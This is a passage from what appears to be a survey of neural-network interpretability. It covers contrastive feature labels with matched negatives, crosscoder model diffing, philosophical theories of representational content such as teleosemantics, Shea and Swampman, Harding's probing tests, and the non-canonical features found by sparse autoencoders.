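4. Add up the results, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and choose the label whose vector matches the total best.

If p is the vector of an activating image and n is that of its partner, both of length one, the subtraction is

v = p − γ(p · n)n

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much to remove. Imagine a unit that responds to cartons, in a dataset where cartons usually have cats in them. Let (1, 0) stand for "carton" and (0, 1) for "cat". An activating image might have the vector (0.6, 0.8), which matches "cat" better than "carton". If its partner shows a cat without a carton, n is (0, 1). With γ = 1, v is (0.6, 0), and "carton" wins. With γ = 0.5, v is (0.6, 0.4), and "carton" still wins, but by less.

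A real unit in an SAE shows the same effect. Nearly all of its top images showed a spider, and methods that used only those images labeled it "spider" or "garden spider". But one top image showed a web with no spider. The matched negatives showed spiders and insects without webs, and the subtraction produced the label "spider web". Images generated from that label activated the unit strongly, while those generated from the spider labels did not.

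The researchers tested 200 units in each of four networks by generating images from each label and measuring the unit's average activation on them, as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. Their method extends SemanticLens, which uses no negatives, and the table compares the two. The labels for both methods came from the same fixed list.

| Units | Without negatives | With matched negatives |
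|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.2% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 35.3% | 37.1% |
| Top-k SAE | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Standard SAE | 29.0% | 34.7% |

Narrow labels score better on tests that generate inputs from the label, so these gains may come partly from the test. On real photographs, the correlation between a label's fit and the unit's activation rose only from 0.233 to 0.242. A different method, which uses the whole range of activations, reached 0.276.

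Matched negatives also helped models write labels from scratch. Bouanani and colleagues showed vision-language models nine activating images and nine matched negatives, and asked for concepts present in all the activating images and none of the negatives. For 200 units, the models produced 529 distinct labels out of 600, compared with 390 when they saw only the activating images. Correlation with the true activations improved significantly for all but one of the models tested, by over 18% in the best case.

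Negatives that are too similar to the positive images can lead to worse labels. For a unit that responded to elephants, the negatives were other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they shared removed most of the animal content, and the method chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. Halving γ gave "African elephant". The problem was worse for skin lesion images, where the two sets had an average similarity of 0.96, so full subtraction (γ = 1) removes about 92% of a vector's squared length. With γ = 1 and only the standard diagnoses as possible labels, the method did worse than SemanticLens. With γ = 0.5 and extra labels written from both sets of images, it did better than all the others. The researchers have no principled way to choose γ.

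Matched negatives can change which label wins a test, as the invented feature shows. The feature fired on 95 dogs on grass, 10 dogs indoors and 5 cats on grass. When the silent images in the test were unrelated ones, "dog" narrowly beat "dog on grass". If we use the 90 silent images of dogs indoors instead, "dog" is wrong about all of them and scores 105 out of 200, while "dog on grass" scores 185. The table adds the label "pet on grass" and another set of negatives.

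| Silent images in the test | "Dog" | "Dog on grass" | "Pet on grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 unrelated images | 215 of 220 | 205 of 220 | 210 of 220 |
| 90 dogs indoors | 105 of 200 | 185 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| 95 cats on grass | 200 of 205 | 190 of 205 | 100 of 205 |
| Dogs indoors and cats on grass | 200 of 295 | 280 of 295 | 190 of 295 |

For a feature that activates on dogs on grass, using indoor dogs as foils shows that the label "dog" is too broad, but "pet on grass" still scores slightly higher than the best label, "dog on grass". Using cats on grass shows that "pet on grass" is too broad, but "dog" then scores highest again. Each set of foils tests only the part of a label on which the foils differ from the activating images, so "dog on grass" scores clearly highest only when the test includes both kinds of foil.

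Labels for real features also do worse against close foils. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests on 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight language models. One model wrote a label for each feature, and another used the label to judge whether the feature would fire on a given excerpt. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a random activating excerpt above a random silent one, so guessing gives 0.5. With silent excerpts drawn at random, the average over the eight models was 0.79. When a feature with a similar direction fired on the silent excerpts, the average fell to 0.68, with a drop in every model. When the labeller and judge swapped roles, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.68. About a third or more of the labels' advantage over guessing came from distinguishing the feature's general neighbourhood from everything else.

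The same idea can apply to a whole activation instead of a single feature. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes COCOA, a method in which the user picks a set of examples, called the corpus, and a set of foils. COCOA scores an image by its average similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foils, measured in the network's activations. Standard attribution methods then show which pixels raise the score. A user could ask, for example, what makes the network represent an X-ray as more like abnormal X-rays than normal ones. Lin and colleagues prove that the score equals the dot product of the image's direction and the difference between the average directions of the corpus and the foils. This difference has the same role as u in the method of Jacovi and colleagues, except that the user builds it from examples.

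*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses contrasts to grade entire SAEs. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of stories, each pair about one subject but from sharply different perspectives. For each pair, the benchmark averages every latent's activation over each story and records the largest difference between the two. It adds a measure of how far the latents' activity on that subject departs from their average over all subjects, then subtracts a sparsity measure weighted by one quarter. The scoring doesn't need a language model as a judge. In 77% of pairwise comparisons between SAEs, CE-Bench and SAEBench, an established set of tests, rated the same SAE as more interpretable. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of one quarter to maximise this agreement, so the figure is probably optimistic. The score also depends on the single latent whose activation differs most between the stories. That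 difference shows that something in the SAE distinguishes them, but doesn't identify what the latent responds to.

### Contrasts between models

A third kind of foil is another model. Companies often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further for a purpose such as chat. We can then ask why the fine-tuned model behaves as it does rather than as the original did. The difference condition excludes features that work the same way in both models from the answer, even if the behaviour depends on them.

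The main tool for this comparison is the crosscoder. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes it as a generalisation of the SAE that rebuilds several sets of activations from one shared set of latents. In the version for comparing models, the encoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes one strength fᵢ for each latent. The decoder has two directions per latent, dᵢ for the original model's activation a and dᵢ′ for the fine-tuned model's activation a′:

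a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

a′ ≈ b′ + f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + …

If both directions have substantial length, the two models share the feature, though fine-tuning may have changed its direction. If dᵢ is close to zero and dᵢ′ is not, the latent helps reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, so fine-tuning may have added the feature.

This reading can go wrong because of the sparsity penalty. In a crosscoder with an L1 penalty, training charges each latent for the size of its contribution to each model. Suppose a feature contributes an amount s to the original model's activation, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with an amount r. The cost is

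(s − r)² + λr

The loss is lowest at r = s − λ/2, or at r = 0 if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a contribution of 2 in the fine-tuned model becomes 1.5, but a contribution of 0.4 in the original model becomes 0. Fine-tuning then appears to have created the latent, although it only strengthened a feature that was already there.

The same penalty can split a shared feature in two. One latent that contributes r to the original model and r′ to the fine-tuned one adds λ(r + r′) to the loss. Two latents that each serve one model add the same amount, λr + λr′. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the split pair looks like one feature that fine-tuning removed and another that it added. A Top-k rule makes this split less likely because it limits the number of active latents, and the pair counts as two.

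Crosscoders can also give different results each time researchers train them, so a latent that appears in only one run is weak evidence of what fine-tuning changed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, across four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important latents reappeared when training started from a different random state. Most of the variation in these activations lies along a single direction, which a crosscoder can rebuild in many equivalent ways. When the researchers handled that direction separately, 83% to 93% of the top latents reappeared.

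In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) continue training a language model's SAE on activations from a version of the model adapted to read images, rather than using a shared set of latents. Each latent keeps its index, so they can measure how far its direction has rotated. They select the latents that are active on visual questions and in the quarter that rotated most. These made up about 5%, 13% and 20% of all latents in three model families.

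They then add a contrast between inputs. To find latents for spatial relations, they keep those that fire clearly more often on questions about position than on general questions about images. They also replace the questions with neutral requests, such as asking for a description of how the items are arranged, and drop any latent that stops firing, since it was probably responding to words like "left". About 60% of the candidates passed this check. In the model built on Llama, 711 of roughly a million latents met all the conditions.

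Removing the direction of a single latent from the top of this list lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model family. Accuracy on general questions changed by at most 1.5 points. In the most extreme case, removing a latent associated with "right side of" lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 31 points and did not lower it on general ones. The averages cover only the latents with the largest effects, and the researchers tested each latent on the examples that activated it most, so a typical latent on the list probably matters less. Still, the results show that comparing a model with the original can lead researchers to features with specific effects.

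### Who chooses the foil

All of these methods need someone or something to supply the foil. A COCOA user picks it by hand, and GPT-4.1 wrote the contrasts in CE-Bench. Bouanani and colleagues use CLIP to select matched negatives, so a difference that CLIP doesn't register doesn't affect the selection. In comparisons between models, the foil is usually the model the developers started from.

A contrastive explanation depends on which foil the asker chooses, but once the foil is fixed, the answer is the same for everyone. If the foil is "cat", each unit of the invented feature widens the gap by 2.0.

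A more serious worry is that someone can choose a foil to get a convenient answer. Suppose a company has to report whether its classifier uses names and pronouns to recognise nurses. In the model that Jacovi and colleagues studied, the effect is 0.07 percentage points with "paralegal" as the foil, which the company could truthfully call negligible, but 3.5 points with "physician". For outputs, a simple safeguard is to compute the effect for every possible foil and report the largest, as Jacovi and colleagues do when they rank foils. Foils for inputs can't be listed in full, because any silent image could be one, and Bouanani and colleagues warn that a specialised dataset may not contain any good ones.

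In conversation, the listener often has to guess the foil. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people make this guess. They wrote 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room, and offered three possible foils for a question about each. One group of participants chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Of three other groups, one judged what might happen next, one judged which alternative was closest to what happened, and one judged what could have happened instead.

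| Judgement | Correlation with the foils people chose |
|---|---|
| What might happen next | 0.58 |
| Which alternative was closest to what happened | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 |

The best predictor of which foil people chose was what they expected in hindsight. Similarity alone predicted their choices less well, although automated methods usually use it to pick matched negatives. The scenes were about everyday human actions, and nobody has shown that people choose foils the same way when they ask about a network's features.

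Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most popular human choice of foil in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. The models' own judgements about what could have happened predicted their choices of foil no better than chance. The researchers suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil.

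The same advice applies to automated labelling. A language model given only a feature's top examples has to supply the contrast itself, and its label depends on which contrast it supplies. For the invented feature, adding pictures that don't activate it would steer the label towards the grass if they showed dogs indoors, and towards the dog if they showed cats on grass.

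## Explaining a feature by what it represents

With enough foils, researchers can establish that "dog on grass" describes a feature's firings better than "dog" or "pet on grass" does. But even the best label has exceptions, and comparing labels doesn't show whether those exceptions are errors. On the representational view, we explain a feature by stating its content, and that content determines which firings are correct. In a common version of this view, content depends on function. Roughly, a feature represents dogs if its function in the network is to respond to dogs. We then need to know what gives a feature its function.

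### Two kinds of function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. Philosophers disagree about why.

In 1975 Robert Cummins proposed that a functional analysis start from something the whole system can do. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* explains that the analysis breaks this capacity down into simpler ones, and that a part's function is its causal contribution to the system's workings. Pumping is the heart's function because it helps explain how the body circulates blood. Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* later combined this account with work on mechanisms.

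Functional analysis suits neural networks because it doesn't require knowing their history. When we explain how the invented image classifier tells dogs from cats, its feature has the function of raising the scores of dog breeds. If we retrained the last layer to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, the same feature might then have the function of indicating grass.

The usual objection is that a part with this kind of function can't malfunction. If a part's function is something it can do, then a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin doesn't have that function, so it isn't malfunctioning. Some of Cummins's followers reply that biology can do without malfunction, and others define it as statistically unusual behaviour. But rarity is a poor guide to error, since a test for a rare disease can give more false alarms than correct warnings. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues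 that the objection is flawed and that functional analysis can accommodate dysfunction.

Selected-effect theories instead base functions on history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Karen Neander's 1991 definition. A body part's function is whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Ruth Millikan defends a similar theory. A faulty pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin because earlier glands were selected for secreting it. Some versions of the theory count only recent selection, because a part can lose its function, as an emu's wings have lost the function of flight.

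Several philosophers allow learning to play the role of natural selection, which lets selected-effect theories of function apply to trained networks. The training algorithm changes weights in the direction that reduces the loss, so a feature exists partly because activity like it improved the outputs on training examples. On a selected-effect theory, the feature's function is whatever effect produced that improvement.

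Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that a network's task is easier to state than an animal's, because engineers train the network on an explicit measure of success. But language models go through several stages of training with different measures. It is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt, which changes no weights, counts as the right kind of process.

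Training an SAE selects a latent's direction because it helps reconstruct activations, which is not evidence of what that direction does for the original network. To apply a selected-effect theory to the direction, we would have to study how the network's own weights came to produce and use activity along it.

### The disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, a feature represents whatever makes it fire. The invented feature would therefore represent "a dog on grass, or one of these 10 indoor dogs, or one of these 5 cats", and all 110 of its firings would be correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory accommodates every apparent error by adding another "or" to what the feature represents.

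| If the feature represents | Wrongly fires on | Wrongly stays off for |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog on grass" | 15 images | 5 images |
| "Dog" | 5 images | 95 images |
| "Pet on grass" | 10 images | 100 images |
| "Whatever makes it fire" | 0 images | 0 images |

Whether the five cats are errors depends on what the feature represents. We can't decide this by choosing the content that produces the fewest errors, because "whatever makes the feature fire" would never produce any.

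Some unexpected firings aren't errors. In the Dallas example, Claude's "Texas" features were active and useful even though the sentence never mentioned Texas. A theory of content should allow the word "Dallas" to activate a Texas feature without making Dallas part of what the feature represents.

The problem also arises with intermediate causes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that when we see a dog, reflected light and an image on the retina come between the dog and the brain activity. A theory of representation has to explain why the activity represents the dog and not the pattern of light. For the classifier, the other things a feature might represent include arrangements of pixels and textures of fur.

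### How theories of content answer it

One way to repair the causal theory is to count only what makes a feature fire in good conditions as part of its content. If the classifier's feature fires on cats only when the photographs are blurred, those firings are errors, but if it also fires on some clear photographs of cats, then cats are part of its content. It is hard to say which conditions are good without first assuming what the feature represents.

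Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense, a state indicates something only if, given the background conditions, that thing is certain to be present whenever the state occurs. On the 1,000 test images, the feature indicates "a dog or a cat", because all 110 of its firings occurred on images containing one or the other. It doesn't indicate "dog on grass", which was true of only 86% of those firings.

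Adding "function" to the definition allows for error, because a state can fail to do what learning selected it to do. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a process can't select a state for indicating dogs unless such states indicated dogs at the time. On the strict definition of indication, every firing during that period must have coincided with a dog. Few features in a trained network are likely to meet this condition.

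Millikan's theory gives more weight to use. A representation's content depends on its "consumers", the systems that have relied on its match with the world to perform their own functions. Here the consumers are the classifier's later layers, which respond to the feature by raising the scores of dog breeds but not of cats. This improves the classification when the picture shows a dog, whether on a lawn or a sofa, and worsens it when the picture shows a cat. The feature therefore represents "dog", and its responses to the five cats are errors.

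A theory based on selection also classes a dog feature's firings on cats as errors. Raising the scores of dog breeds for pictures of cats would have increased the loss, so training preserved the feature despite these firings. Whether the feature represents "dog" or "fur with a certain texture" is harder to settle on this theory. If the feature detects dogs by their fur, training selected it for responding to both. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*, the main objection to theories of this kind is that they can't assign determinate functions, and so can't assign determinate contents.

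Dretske's own example was a type of ocean bacterium that contains tiny magnets. The magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which in its habitat leads down to oxygen-free water, where it can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upwards to its death. We could say that the bacterium has misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is, or that it has correctly detected the local magnetic field.

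Dretske replied that determinate content requires an ability to keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues, such as magnetism or dim light, covers everything that could activate the state. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is fixed after all. If a network's weights stay fixed after training, its list is already fixed before anyone uses the network.

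Other theories explain representation by structural correspondence. A map represents a city partly because the relations among its marks match the relations among the streets. Williams and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could use such theories to develop alternatives to information-based methods. A single feature has too little structure for this, so the theory has to consider a family of features. If the distances between the directions for dogs, wolves, cats and cars reflected how similar those things are, a feature's place in the pattern could make its content "dog".

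However, one structure can match the world in several ways. Suppose a model stores the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. The order of the days fits equally well whichever point we call Monday, so we need something besides structure to determine which day each point represents.

Landau and Keren raise a related objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models develop similar representations because they all approximate one underlying reality. Its supporters found that inputs with similar activations in one model tend to have similar activations in another, even when one model processes text and the other images. Landau and Keren argue that this finding doesn't establish what either model represents. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models are more likely to appear similar by chance. Many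 of the reported effects disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, though some of the more local similarities remained.

### Shea's account and the Swampman objection

Nicholas Shea combines parts of these theories. On his account, representations are internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation or a structural correspondence. They interact in internal processes that help the system perform a task. A stabilising process, such as natural selection or learning, explains why the system performs that task reliably. The invented feature correlates with both dogs and grass. If the task is to name the animal, the correlation with dogs does more to explain the classifier's successes, so Shea's account supports interpreting the feature as "dog".

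Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who consistently reads a map of Toronto with north and south reversed will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. Yetman requires only robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. On this account, a state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

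Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment challenges every theory that requires a state to have the right history in order to represent something. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of a human being. Swampman would behave just like the original person, yet on a strict selected-effect theory its internal states would represent nothing. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this result for Swampman's first moments. Its states can acquire content once it starts interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback.

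A similar case arises for networks if a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of the trained classifier. The two networks would give the same scores to every picture, but on a selected-effect theory only the trained one would represent dogs, so only the trained one could make errors about them. Examining weights and activations wouldn't reveal this difference, so if selection determines content, researchers need to know how a network was made as well as how it works. Shea's reply is less help here, since a network with fixed weights doesn't learn from feedback. But users might keep the random network because it works and discard the alternatives, which would be a form of selection between networks.

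### Harding's three conditions

Researchers need to test claims about particular features before philosophers agree on a theory of content. Harding proposes an experiment for each of three conditions: information, use and possible misrepresentation. She applies them to the pattern of activations that a layer produces across a task's inputs. She regards the conditions, which Geiger, Harding and Icard also use, as elements that many theories share, not as a strict definition.

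To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict the property Z from the activation h, then check it on new inputs. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z given h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z given h) is what remains once we know the activation. The probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half of all subjects are plural, for example, H(Z) is one bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether the subject is plural.

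We can test whether a system uses information about a property by intervening to make the property harder to read from the activation. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers read it, Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins for those layers. The intervention must make the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the system was using the information.

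Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an intervention changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using information about whether the subject is singular. If the intervention instead produces 99% "was" and 1% "were", it has disturbed something else, probably the tense.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers change the activation to move the probes' predictions towards the property's true value, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented the property. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone explains the error by saying BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, changing the activation so that the probes predict "noun" should make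 BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

We can apply this test to the invented feature by turning it off for two pictures on which it fired, assuming that this changes no other information.

| Picture | Strength | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on grass | 2 | "Retriever" 6.0, "cat" 5.0 | "Retriever" 2.0, "cat" 5.0 |
| Retriever indoors | 1 | "Retriever" 5.5, "cat" 4.0 | "Retriever" 3.5, "cat" 4.0 |

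Turning the feature off corrects the answer for the cat picture. This fits "dog" and "dog on grass", since neither is true of the picture, but counts against "pet on grass", which is. Turning the feature off for the indoor retriever makes a correct answer wrong. If the feature represented "dog on grass", its firing there would have been an error, and removing it should have helped. The test therefore favours treating the feature as an unreliable detector of "dog", even though "dog on grass" best describes what activates it.

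This result depends on the task, which Harding stipulates instead of deriving from the network's history. Stipulating the task avoids the Swampman problem, but it means that what a feature represents depends on the task chosen. If the classifier's task were to find photographs taken on lawns, firing on the cat would be correct.

The tests are also idealised, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding suggests training several probes for each property and comparing an intervention's side effects with those of random changes of the same size. If two properties are so closely correlated that researchers can't change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

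### The criticism of iterative null-space projection

Harding uses these standards to assess a popular way of removing information, iterative null-space projection. Researchers train a linear probe for a property and remove from the activations the directions the probe relies on. They then train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to test whether BERT relies on the boundaries of relative clauses when matching a verb to its subject. According to the paper, the projection removes information that correlates linearly with the property and preserves unrelated information.

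Harding disputes that the method reliably preserves other information. Suppose one probe reads property A along the direction (1, 0) and another reads property B along (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (2, 1), the reading for B is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Removing A's direction leaves (0, 1), and the reading for B falls to 0.8. If the output then gets worse, the cause might be the loss of A or damage to B. Some directions must overlap when there are more properties than dimensions, as researchers expect under superposition.

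The method also removes only information that linear probes can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. Yet the method removes more of the linearly detectable information than Harding's test requires, because it makes linear probes completely uncertain when a smaller change would be enough. Harding still thinks it can give a rough indication of what a model uses. For a more precise test, she suggests adjusting the activation gradually and penalizing every change in the predictions of probes for other properties.

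### What different fields mean by "representation"

Many studies of networks apply the word "representation" to states that would fail Harding's conditions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and sorts the uses into three levels.

| Level | What makes an internal state a representation of something | Typical evidence |
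|---|---|---|
| Information | It carries information about that thing | A correlation |
| Usability | Its information is relevant to a goal, in a format the system could use, or both | A linear probe |
| Use | It affects later processing or behaviour in a way that fits its content | An intervention |

If a feature represents whatever it carries information about, it can represent many things at once and can't misrepresent any of them. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a brain area that responds to faces and, hypothetically, responds in the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. By this standard, the area represents "a face or something like one". If its task is to find people, however, its response to an outlet is an error. When researchers also know how the rest of the brain uses the response, they can explain particular mistakes, such as a person reaching for an object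 that isn't there.

They don't rank the levels, because each serves a different kind of research. In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, visitors to their poster placed themselves at different levels. Some used a less demanding notion in their publications than in their own thinking, and none did the reverse.

Content can also depend on who or what uses a representation. The user might be the whole system, one of its parts or someone outside it. A baby's distress represents the baby's own condition to the baby, but it represents a need for help within the larger system of baby and parent. Similarly, if a separate program used the classifier's feature to find outdoor photographs, the feature might represent grass for that program and dogs for the classifier.

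### Propositions and attitudes

The features discussed so far represent concepts, such as "dog" or "Texas". Williams and colleagues report David Chalmers's (2025) argument that talk of "features" obscures other possibilities. A network might also represent a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to explain AI systems in terms of propositions and the systems' attitudes towards them.

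A list of active concepts doesn't determine which proposition a network represents. If features for "dog", "cat" and "chase" are active, the network might represent that the dog is chasing the cat or that the cat is chasing the dog. Researchers would have to find out how the network encodes which animal is chasing the other. Williams and colleagues consider it an open question whether and how models build propositions from simpler representations.

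Knowing which proposition a feature represents is not enough to determine the attitude toward it, such as belief or intention. Believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire. The attitude also affects what counts as an error. If the house isn't on fire, the belief is false, but the intention is only unfulfilled. A label such as "fire in the house" would therefore not show whether the feature's activity was mistaken.

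Researchers have looked for beliefs by training probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes failed to generalise. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it in a way that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and used interventions to test whether the directions they found affected the model's outputs appropriately. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief that a representation can meet to different degrees.

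### Whether content adds anything

A sceptic can object that what a feature represents adds nothing to the causal explanation. We worked out how turning off the feature would change the cat and retriever scores using only its strength and its effect per unit. Yetman quotes William Ramsey making a similar complaint, that researchers call almost any state between a network's input and output a representation. The word therefore often means no more than "causally relevant", a view Ramsey calls "utterly vacuous".

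Yetman replies that contents unify explanations of robust behaviour. His example, borrowed from Shea, is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An explanation in terms of nerve cells would differ for each route. If the squirrel represents its goal and the layout of the garden, one explanation covers all the routes. The invented feature might likewise respond to a retriever's face in one photograph and to its coat in another. "It represents dogs" would cover both cases and predict that the feature also helps the classifier identify dogs in snow, which a record of the original photographs would not.

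Saying what a feature represents also lets us classify its responses as correct or mistaken. We can't do this from the causal process alone, because the feature raises the "retriever" score in the same way for a dog and for a cat. The sceptic can answer that people supply the standard of correctness when they decide what the classifier is for. Selected-effect theorists disagree because they think training gave the network its own standard. Baker and colleagues think it matters less which states really are representations than whether a system has the structure that a particular account attributes to it.

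Yetman's reply works only where one content covers many different cases, so it has to be justified separately for each feature. The sentences that most activated BERT's neuron 221 had a different theme in each dataset. Researchers could trace all the neuron's causes and effects and still find no content that made the account simpler.

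## Whether a network has one correct set of features

All five ways of explaining a feature start from a unit someone has already picked out. In the invented image classifier, researchers isolated one direction that activates mainly for dogs on grass. Another method might have found one direction for dogs and another for lawns, or separate directions for retrievers on grass and spaniels on grass. The researchers would then want to know whether any of these sets of features is the correct one.

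Realists think that training leaves one definite set of features in a network, which researchers discover more or less well. Williams and colleagues find this assumption in phrases such as "the true, disentangled features" and "carving neural networks at their joints", both from reviews of the field. Pluralists hold that several ways of dividing up a network can be legitimate because they serve different purposes. Sceptics suspect that many reported features are products of the method that found them. A realist about features can still be sceptical of those found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

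The dispute has practical consequences. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that some researchers hope to list every feature of a model and then check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. For this plan to work, the list must be complete and the model must really use the features on it.

### Splitting and absorption

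In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) state that a realist should expect such a list to be unique, complete and made up of atomic features, which don't divide into smaller ones. They call a list with all three properties canonical. Some earlier researchers had conjectured that a large enough SAE would find one.

One difficulty is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger SAE, it split into separate latents for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary characters. A realist can accept both the broad and the narrow latents, since "dog" and "spaniel" are both real categories. But researchers choose the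 number of latents, and they have found nothing in the network that determines where splitting should stop.

Feature absorption causes more trouble because the broad latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. Suppose an SAE has one latent for tokens that start with the letter L and another for the token "lion". We would expect both to fire on "lion", but the general latent may not, because the specific one also encodes that the token starts with L. The Arabic-script latent similarly missed some instances of "al-".

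The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "lion" is g + s, where g is the direction for an initial L, s is the direction for everything else about the word, and the two are perpendicular with length one. Two latents, one for each direction, can reconstruct the activation with a strength of 1 each, which adds 2λ to the loss under an L1 penalty. A single latent with the direction (g + s)/√2 can reconstruct it with a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "lion" latent that also carries the initial letter, so the general latent for an initial L is not needed to reconstruct the activation.

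*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes tests for both effects in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. To measure splitting, the researchers predicted a token's first letter from one latent, then from two. If the second latent raised the F1 score by more than a set amount, they counted the feature for that letter as split. The score rose sharply for L but hardly changed for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was more common in SAEs that were both wider and sparser. A larger SAE therefore doesn't simply represent the same features more precisely.

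### SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured how much the error in reconstructing the activations changed. The error fell if an added latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and rose if the latent duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented.

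A latent's direction helped predict which of these would happen. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. In the GPT-2 SAEs, an added latent tended to lower the error if its similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE had a similarity to it of about 0.3. The smallest SAE's error was 3.29 on text where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere.

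Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, but many latents in large ones are not atomic. To represent coloured shapes, a small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two at a time. A larger one might have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use one at a time, which is sparser but adds no information.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of a large SAE's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 units. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o mini was given only the labels of a latent's units, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

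However, the meta-SAE is itself an SAE whose size the researchers chose, and it explains only 55% of the variance in the directions it rebuilds. Its units may be no closer to the network's own features than the latents they combine to form. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size yields a unique, complete and atomic list of features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists.

### SAEs with different random seeds

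Researchers can give reasons for choosing one SAE size over another, but not for choosing one random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights, over another. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. To compare two SAEs, they paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

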